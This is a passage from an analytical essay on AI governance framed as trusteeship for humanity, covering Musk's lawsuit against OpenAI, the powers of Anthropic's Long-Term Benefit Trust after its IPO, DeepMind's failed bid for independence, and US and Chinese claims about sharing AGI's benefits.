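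Musk was an awkward representative for humanity in other ways too. He owned a competing AI company, xAI, and had tried to buy OpenAI's assets in February 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he sought hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, described the issue as whether OpenAI had broken its "charitable commitments to Musk". He was trying to enforce the terms of his gifts, which might not match what other people needed from OpenAI.

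In the same order, she barred OpenAI from telling the jury that the attorneys general had not objected to the restructuring. Witnesses could mention the negotiations but not the outcome. Nobody from either office would testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have questioned them about it. The memorandum also said it would have no effect on other cases. The court therefore considered OpenAI's conduct separately from the review by the officials who represent its beneficiaries.

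The trial began on 27 April 2026 with nine jurors. Their verdict was advisory, because judges traditionally decide claims about trusts. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, they unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims "as untimely", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). She confirmed the dismissal in a written order two days later.

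Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so his claim had to rest on harm after August 2021. The cut-off for unjust enrichment was August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jurors' quick decision is understandable, given what Musk knew before those dates. Altman had sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". But Musk said he concluded only in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a profit-making venture, and there is no evidence that Altman told him about the size of the profit cap or the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's assets.

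Time limits on lawsuits protect people from having to defend old decisions after memories have faded. But they also favour a trustee that abandons its purpose gradually. The first small change may give a donor little to complain about, and by the time the whole change is visible, it may be too late to sue.

Under the verdict form, jurors were not to consider whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust if they found the claim too late. Musk nevertheless wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it". OpenAI's lawyer, Bill Savitt, said the lawsuit was contrived after the fact. The court had endorsed neither view. Musk was allowed to sue, unlike Ethiopia and Liberia in 1966, but his case, like theirs, did not establish whether the trustee had broken its trust.

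Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Because the competition claims were still open, he first needed either a final judgment on the whole case or special permission to appeal early. He asked for an early judgment on 19 May. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), written after 10 August, reports that the judge had not granted it and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The judge had meanwhile appointed a mediator to try to settle the entire dispute. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. xAI has a separate appeal against OpenAI before the Ninth Circuit, over trade secrets. Another case brought by Musk's companies, set for trial in Texas in March 2027, is about competition between chatbots.

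California's attorney general has longer to sue than Musk did, because state law allows ten years for a lawsuit to enforce a charitable trust. The deadline for a suit over the 2019 transfer of assets to the capped-profit company would be about 2029. In the memorandum, the attorney general agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring, provided that OpenAI had left out no important facts, but gave up no other rights.

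## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and DeepMind's attempt at independence

Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation with no controlling charity like the OpenAI Foundation. Its stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its founders doubted that being a public benefit corporation was enough because, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. In 2023 the company therefore gave a trust the power to choose some directors.

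### How the trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees pursue a stated aim instead of serving particular people. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust's purpose matches the company's, so trustees must make sure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. Their loyalty is therefore divided from the start, whereas the trustee in *Keech* had to consider only the infant.

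The trustees' power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect and remove directors. At first they could choose one of the five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four years.

The company must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. A warning gives the trustees time to lobby or replace their directors, but it doesn't let them forbid the step. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in a Swiss magazine, says that the trust can stop company decisions, but other accounts of its powers suggest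 that it could do so only through the board. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Neither the company nor anyone else can appoint a trustee over the sitting trustees' objections.

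The trustees can change the trust's terms by agreement with the stockholders. Until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, they could also do so by agreement with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees, and the required supermajority grows over time.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company had not published the details, including how large a supermajority could override the trustees.

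Anthropic answers that the trust is an experiment, and that people rarely get such a design right on the first try. It said in 2023 that it was not yet ready to recommend the structure to others. Five people who choose their own successors could also misuse control of a powerful company, so it is reasonable to worry about a bad design. But the stockholders, who can override them, have the most to gain from a weaker trust. Requiring that a court also approve changes to the trust would have protected against bad trustees without giving this power to investors alone.

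### The trustees and their directors

In 2026, the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic listed three other trustees at the time: Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's supreme court. None of them owns shares in Anthropic, and they are paid only for their time.

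Only Shah remains of the first five trustees. That group included Paul Christiano, who had founded a research centre on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can ask Anthropic for information and resources, so they don't need to be machine learning researchers, but they would still often depend on Anthropic's staff to explain how dangerous its models are.

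By October 2026 the trust filled four of the board's seven seats. It had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other stockholders' seats were held by Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Since those seats were taken, Loops infers that the trust also chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

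The trust's fourth board seat was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders, and Dario Amodei normally had the deciding vote in a tie. For about five months, the trust had the right to a board majority but did not use it.

### What the share listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its prospectus set up five classes of stock, only one of which was for sale, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

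| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary investors | One vote per share |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters |
| T | The trust | Elects the majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than founders | A few special matters |
| N | Business partners | Almost none |

The founders' company votes as a majority of the founders decides. If they cannot form a majority, its votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The prospectus justifies this control by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (The Straits Times). Truman offered much the same assurance about the American people and the atomic bomb.

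The new structure protects Anthropic's mission from outside investors more than from the founders. Even if every public shareholder wanted to abandon the mission, they could not outvote the founders or the trust. The trust alone chooses three directors, and the founders' majority normally decides the election of another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

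The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei will sit on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. The trust's formal right to elect those directors therefore helps the founders limit the trust's power in practice.

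After reading the prospectus, thezvi also concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They may care more about the mission than an ordinary investor does, but they also have a lot of money at stake. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder held more than 240 million Class A shares, some of them as options, which are worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have promised to give 80 per cent of their wealth to charity, which reduces their personal interest in a high share price but still leaves each of them with several billion dollars.

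The founders' special share can end. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. The founders' and employees' special shares then disappear, while the trust keeps its own. The trust therefore becomes much stronger after most of the founders have left, which could be long after Anthropic has made its most important decisions about AGI.

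### Who may sue the trustees

If the trustees stopped caring about humanity and re-elected whichever directors the chief executive liked, the trust agreement would let only Anthropic and groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough go to court. Members of the public could not sue, and they would have no obvious official to write to, because the Delaware statute that Anthropic's lawyers cite covers trusts for noncharitable purposes, while the attorney general usually protects charitable ones. Someone might argue that benefiting humanity is charitable whatever the trust calls itself, but that argument would be hard to win because the trustees also have to consider stockholders' profits.

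Anthropic and its stockholders can sue the trustees, but neither has much reason to do so on her behalf. The trustees elect a large part of the board that would decide whether Anthropic should sue them. Stockholders are more likely to complain that the trustees cared too much about humanity than too little.

Stockholders can more easily sue the directors over the balance between profit and the public benefit, and the listing made this easier still. In a private company, Delaware requires the people suing to own at least 2 per cent of the shares between them. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less than 2 per cent, and at Anthropic's offer price $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. A pension fund in Seoul could therefore gain the right to sue by buying shares, while people there have no such right simply as members of humanity. The fund would probably still lose,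 because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

Outsiders have no right to information from the trustees either. The trustees can ask Anthropic for whatever they reasonably need, although it may withhold confidential customer information or refuse requests that cost far more than they are worth. In October 2026 loops complained that two important documents were still secret: the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trustees could choose.

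As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish its finances and the risks it faces. It warned in its prospectus that its models might take harmful actions and that its insurance might not cover the damage. But securities law exists to inform investors, so it does not require the trustees to publish their advice to the company or reveal whether the company took it.

Law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted by HeadTopics, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable for safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, says the real test will come when the public benefit is expensive. Anthropic has warned investors in its prospectus that the company's structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, so they will find it harder to complain if that happens.

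### The pledge to pause

Anthropic had already faced a conflict between safety and competition before it listed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as AI capabilities became more dangerous. If the safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would pause training more powerful models. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

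The company gave several reasons. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Tests had also been less clear than Anthropic had hoped, so it could be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had been slow to regulate, and some of the strictest safeguards, such as protection against hackers working for powerful states, were probably beyond any single company. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

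The first reason is a serious one, because humanity might be worse off if Anthropic paused and a reckless competitor built AGI a few months later. A trustee should not keep to a method that harms the beneficiary. Anthropic also announced and explained the change, whereas Altman left OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival out of his principles without mentioning the omission. A company that knows it would break a promise is more honest if it withdraws the promise first.

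But competition was predictable, since Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A pledge to pause would matter only if pausing meant losing ground to them. People who had relied on the pledge learned that Anthropic could withdraw it once it became burdensome. Anthropic wrote the terms, judged that they no longer worked, and replaced them, whereas a private trustee who finds the terms of a trust unworkable can ask a court to change them, and the beneficiary can object.

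Formally, the trust played a small part in this. The earlier policy required the board to consult the trustees before approving changes, but not to get their consent. The trust also had not yet filled a majority of the board's seats, because Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment only in April. The trustees may have agreed with the change, which would be a legitimate judgement, but there seems to be no public record of their advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether they debated it at length or were simply informed.

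The trustees may have a larger role in checking the new reports. *The Filing*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, says they can request an external review, but it is a weak source for this claim. An external review would help most if the reviewers could publish their disagreements with Anthropic.

Anthropic has since applied similar reasoning to slowing AI development in general. By thezvi's account, its prospectus commits it to accept outside evaluators inside the company whatever its competitors do, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Stopping alone would also cost more than it would have in 2023. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. Anthropic would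 owe much of that money even if it were not training a new model.

### DeepMind and its owner

Anthropic's founders could set up a trust because they still controlled their company. They put an early version of it into the documents for a 2021 funding round, so later investors knew about it before they invested. DeepMind's founders tried to get similar protection from a company that already owned DeepMind.

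Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Interest from Facebook gave the founders some bargaining power, and Google agreed to two unusual conditions: it would set up an ethics board, and it would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. The magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that, under a confidential agreement, this board would control any AGI that DeepMind built.

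On paper, that was a stronger promise than anything in Anthropic's arrangement, since it concerned the technology itself and not just the choice of directors. But Google never published the names of the board's members, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015. Musk attended that meeting and helped to found OpenAI a few months later. Because the agreement was secret, people outside Google could not enforce it or find out whether Google was keeping it.

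After Google reorganised under a parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure without shareholders, like that of some nonprofits. They argued that no single company should control powerful AI. Google refused, and DeepMind's managers told staff that spring that the talks were over. Google planned to have a council made up mostly of its own executives review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

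Google had an ordinary business reason to refuse DeepMind independence. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and that year Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Alphabet's directors would have had trouble explaining to shareholders why they had paid for the research and then given up control of the results. Independence might not have changed much, because DeepMind would still have needed outside funding and computing power.

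Google already owned DeepMind when the founders asked it to bind itself, so it could refuse. The founders could threaten to leave, but Google would have kept the company and its technology. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge. In February 2025 it revised its published AI principles to remove a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

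## The United States and China as builders of AGI for the world

Google could refuse DeepMind's founders because it owned their company, but a government can overrule owners by forbidding exports, classifying research or taking over laboratories. Some people expect the United States or China to take charge of AGI before any company finishes building it.

A government in that position could make three different claims to the rest of the world:

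1. National advantage: "We will lead in AI, and our own people will be richer and safer for it."
2. Shared benefit: "Our lead will be good for you too."
3. Trusteeship: "We hold this technology for you."

Only a government that claims trusteeship accepts a duty to people abroad. They may gain a great deal from a government that promises shared benefit, but it owes them nothing if it changes its mind. Its position is much like that of a baker in a hungry town, who does a lot of good by selling bread but works for himself and may raise his prices or close the shop.

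### What American officials have claimed

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. In his foreword, President Trump appealed to national advantage, calling it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also offers American chips, models and software to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, partly so that they don't buy from America's rivals.

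Officials put more weight on shared benefit when they spoke to foreigners. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation presented a vision of "empowering global allies with cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The delegation's leader, Michael Kratsios, also spoke about rejecting global governance. The offer of "sovereign" AI is almost the opposite of trusteeship, since the buyer is supposed to control what it buys. A country that controlled its own AGI would not need a trustee, but one that runs American models on American chips still depends on the United States for replacements and upgrades.

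On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints most of it. The signatories want "a positive future for the American people and the world" and believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors read the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

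The Accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common government-appointed auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Its four promises concern preventing harm, which would help people everywhere if the companies kept them, but they don't cover who controls the technology or who receives the gains. An executive order issued the same day gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", but a definition helps outsiders only if someone has obligations to them once a system meets it.

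None of these texts repeats Truman's claim to hold a dangerous technology as a "sacred trust". This is more honest in one respect, because the United States is not promising foreigners a loyalty it cannot guarantee.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Two private proposals from 2024 come closer to trusteeship. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so it would not have to nationalise them.

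He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought it was the only sane option. He argued that no startup could keep its models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world.

Aschenbrenner suggested that the United States make two offers to other countries. Close allies would join a pact like the wartime Quebec Agreement on the atomic bomb. He wanted to include Britain because DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO countries for their industry. Other countries, including dictatorships, would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, and a promise that the United States would not use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on how they used AI.

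The Quebec Agreement is a poor model, because Congress later barred the sharing of nuclear secrets with Britain in the McMahon Act. Aschenbrenner is also vague about when the benefits would arrive. Companies would develop civilian uses once "the initial peril has passed", and the United States would presumably judge when that was. A government that feared another rival or rogue system could delay those uses for decades.

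### Amodei's coalition

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing the supply of chips, building quickly and keeping key equipment from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior, and would distribute AI's benefits to more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". He hoped its worst adversaries would eventually be so isolated that they would stop competing and accept the same bargain.

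Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei makes a much more demanding claim when he writes, about medicine and economic growth in poor countries, of the "dignity and equality that we owe to every human being on earth". If AI's benefits are owed to people, it is hard to see how a coalition could justify withholding them until those people's governments supported its foreign policy. The uncle in the private trust could not withhold his niece's school fees until she took his side in a family quarrel. Amodei could reply that the coalition would share medicines with everyone and bargain only with chips or military protection, but he does not make this distinction.

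Both men are really describing an exchange, which has some advantages over a trust. A country that gives something up in return for a benefit can insist on terms and write them into a treaty. But it has to make its concession early. If Brazil closed its AI laboratories, its researchers would leave and its computers would go out of date. If the United States were slow to share a cancer drug ten years later, Brazil could hardly restart the laboratories in response.

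Ukraine made a similar bargain in 1994. It gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. The promises did not protect Ukraine from Russia, which seized Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine had never fully controlled the weapons, though, so it may have given up less than people often suppose.

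Amodei revised his proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), which describes members of the coalition more as partners. They would freely share chips and the machines that make them, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and keep "full authority" over their own affairs. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. He would also like the coalition to help bring AI's benefits to developing countries and, ideally, to include the whole world. But members would deny chips to adversaries, and he wants life outside the coalition to become "less and less attractive".

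A member of this coalition would be better off than a country that only received American help, because it would have its own chips. It would benefit from American restraint only in the way allies always do. Countries outside the coalition would face a power that controlled something they needed and intended to use that control to pressure them.

### Rivals and critics

The governments that the coalition wants to outcompete would act before it won. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any state that tries to dominate AI endangers the others. It could lose control of its system, which would put everyone at risk. If it keeps control, it may be able to find its rivals' submarines and missile launchers, shoot down any missiles they fire in retaliation, and leave their fate "subject to its will".

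Hendrycks and colleagues expect threatened states to respond with sabotage, from quiet cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. On this view, even a sincere American promise to share the benefits would not help much, because Beijing would still fear the United States' ability to attack. Washington would have the same fear if China were ahead. Sabotage may be less reliable than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, since a state could hide or disperse a project, but their account of why rivals would want to try it seems right.

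In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the plan "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests", whatever one's politics. His main reason is that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a race could end with no country in charge. If he is right, it is too early to argue about who should be trustee, because nobody would yet be able to control the AGI they held in trust.

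The magazine Current Affairs objects to Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, pointing to what the United States has recently done to other countries. Amodei himself worries in his 2026 essay that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he cites the East India Company as a warning about companies. But most of the checks he proposes on governments protect a government's own citizens. For example, he proposes a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States but accepts that there is a case for using them against foreign adversaries.

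### China's "public good"

China's government also seeks national advantage. In 2017 it set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

On 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration released its AI plan, Chinese Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI might become a game for only a few countries and companies. China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan there. The plan describes AI as a potential international public good, calls for respect for national sovereignty, and supports helping poorer countries with computing infrastructure and training. It also gives the United Nations a central role, which American officials reject.

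To economists, a "public good" is something nobody can stop others from using, such as the light from a lighthouse. If China made AGI available on those terms, the world would not need a trustee. The Action Plan's claim of shared benefit is worded more generously than the American one, but the plan consists of recommendations and does not oblige China to release any particular system.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies have given the claim more substance by publishing many of their models' weights, the numbers a computer needs to run them. Once a hospital in Nairobi has downloaded a model, nobody in Beijing can take it back, so the hospital doesn't have to trust anyone's promise to keep supplying it. This is a better guarantee than most of the legal guarantees trustees have offered. But it covers only the models already released. A company or the Chinese government could keep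 the next one secret, and might do so because it was powerful enough to count as AGI. There would also be a real safety argument for secrecy, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after its weights are published.

Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. China presented it as a way to spread AI skills, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries and coordinate rules, and left the details for talks with interested governments. Such a body can give its members votes and a regular forum for complaints. But to supervise China as a trustee, it would need to be able to question Chinese officials about China's strongest models and receive complaints from people affected by them. The UN Trusteeship Council had similar powers over the governments it supervised. An organisation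 that ran training courses and wrote technical standards could be very useful without these powers.

China also restricts exports when doing so serves its interests. In October 2025 it announced that foreign firms would need its permission to sell some products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. The rule would also have applied to firms in countries that had no part in China's dispute with the United States. China suspended the rule for a year after reaching a trade deal with the United States.

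### Voters, courts and budgets

Suppose the US government controls an AI system that can find cures, but has enough computing power to work on only ten diseases at a time. A senator from Ohio hears every day from constituents with diabetes or Alzheimer's, and malaria ranks eleventh. The senator may be kind and regret this, but nobody likely to catch malaria can vote against her, and a rival could attack her for helping people abroad before Ohioans.

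A parent in Nairobi could not sue either. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. Congress could pass a law giving them a claim to AI's benefits, but it could also repeal that law, and they would have no part in the vote.

American aid shows how such a promise might fare. In 2003 President George W. Bush started a programme against HIV that has saved millions of lives, mostly in Africa, so voters and their representatives do sometimes spend heavily on people who cannot reward them. But in 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid within days of taking office and closed the agency that delivered much of it. Some American organisations sued over unpaid grants, but patients in Kenya had no comparable case to bring.

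China has no contested national elections, and its courts answer to the Communist Party, but its leaders still have reason to fear unemployment or anger at home more than disappointment in Kenya. Anthropic has argued that responsibility for AI's rules should rest with "democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes". Many Kenyans might agree that an elected American government is safer than China's, but they cannot vote in American elections.

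If the United States or China built AGI as a trustee for humanity, its government would have a conflict of interest in the ordinary legal sense. It already owes a duty to its own citizens, and it would owe another to everyone else over the same chips, medicines and weapons. An uncle who managed money for both his own children and his niece would have a similar conflict, but he would have to keep separate accounts.

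### Who got the chips

American controls on advanced AI chips show how the United States has treated other countries when it had a scarce resource to allocate. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, could buy the chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could import, and China, Russia and other adversaries could buy almost none.

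Poland was in the middle group. The United States is bound by the NATO treaty to help defend Poland, but Poland had no right to American chips and could only protest. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was scrapping the rule. This removed the limits on Poland and ended the guaranteed priority of the eighteen favoured countries. Foreign governments had no vote on adopting the rule or on scrapping it.

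The new administration made separate deals. In November 2025 it allowed one company in the United Arab Emirates and another in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips. Neither country is a democracy. Both countries had promised very large investments in the United States. The companies had to meet American security requirements. The next month Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved customers in China if the US government got 25 per cent of the proceeds.

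A trustee may keep dangerous property away from people who would misuse it, and advanced chips can train systems that plan attacks or break into computers, so export controls are not disloyal in themselves. This defence is harder to accept when the US government allowed H200 sales to China in return for a payment to the Treasury. The payment did not make the chip safer, and if the chip was already safe enough to sell, the government was charging foreigners for permission to buy an ordinary product. Trump's supporters could answer that the sales kept Chinese firms dependent on American technology, which is a normal aim for a government but one of national advantage.

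### Who got the models

Access to the strongest models has depended even more on private decisions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding weaknesses in software to release to the public. It gave access to about fifty organisations so that they could repair important programs before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners it named were American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model through voluntary cooperation with the company.

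This was a sensible way to handle a dangerous tool, and repairs to widely used software protect people in every country. But a bank in Warsaw or Seoul that wanted to check its own systems had to ask Anthropic for access. The British government was in a stronger position because it had built an institute whose work the companies valued, though it still had no treaty entitling it to see the next model.

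The American government has sought earlier access to advanced AI models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government "priority access". Officials have good reasons to see a dangerous model early, since they have to protect hospitals and power grids. Officials in other countries have the same reasons, and their hospitals may run the same software.

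Allied governments have signed several documents on AI with the United States, but these mostly state aims. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, an American-led statement on the supply chains for chips and AI, opens with a commitment to prosperity and security "for our peoples", meaning those of the signatories. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's foreign ministry, governments "express our desire to pursue" an approach that promotes innovation. A shared desire, unlike a right, is hard for a government to insist on when the other side would rather refuse.

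So allies have mostly received favours, which were valuable and came to them more often than to other countries. Japan and the Netherlands can also bargain, because chipmakers depend on their machines. Kenya has very little that the United States needs for AI, so it depends more than Japan does on a promise to humanity and is less able to enforce one.

### What a state can offer that a company cannot

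Aschenbrenner makes the strong counterargument that the realistic alternative to government control may be control by a few companies, and that the US government has courts, a legislature, a constitution and officers who are supposed to refuse illegal orders. He calls the argument "Burkean" because these institutions have restrained power for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman, which was reversed within five days, supports his claim about the laboratories.

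Accountability at home also protects foreigners when they share the voters' interests. Americans don't want an AI system to escape control or help somebody start a pandemic, so a Congress that prevented either would also protect Kenyans. Accountability to American voters would help Kenyans much less in decisions about how to divide the gains from AI. Parliament's supervision of the East India Company had the same weakness, since it restrained the Company without putting Indian welfare first.

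The second advantage is a public record. Legislators can hold hearings and publish evidence, and almost anyone, including foreigners, can request documents under the US Freedom of Information Act. Companies have no comparable duty to the public. But the Act exempts properly classified information, and a government AGI project would produce a lot of it. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's senior officials. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was keeping even its framework for advanced models from the public, which annoyed smaller AI companies. If the rules for private companies are secret, outsiders would probably see little of a military project.

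States can also make treaties, which may be their greatest advantage over companies. A government can accept duties to other governments that, under international law, its own legislature cannot simply cancel, and it can agree in advance to let a court decide disputes. Neither the White House Accord nor China's Action Plan does this. The United States signed a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights in 2024, but the convention lets governments exempt national security and creates no duty to share AI's benefits. The United States and China have also struggled to agree on less ambitious measures. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that Trump had turned down such calls despite progress at his summit with Xi.

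Aschenbrenner models his proposed offer to the world partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Most countries that signed it promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though they have kept their weapons. The treaty has probably helped to keep the number of nuclear states below ten, and many countries have received reactors, training and medical isotopes, which is much more than Truman's "sacred trust" ever gave them.

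In 2014 the Marshall Islands filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice, asking it to enforce the promise to negotiate. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. In 2016 the judges dismissed those three cases because they found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. They split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's second vote decided it, as in the South West Africa case fifty years earlier. The United States had not consented to the court's jurisdiction, so the case against it never began.

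## Is trusteeship for humanity a form of paternalism?

Leopold and South Africa broke the promises that came with their trusts, and a stronger court might have made them behave better. But the charge of paternalism applies even to a trustee that keeps every promise. A ruler acts paternalistically when he overrides or bypasses people's choices for what he takes to be their good. If the holder of AGI cured most diseases and shared the gains fairly, people could still object that it had made their decisions for them.

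### The objection in premises

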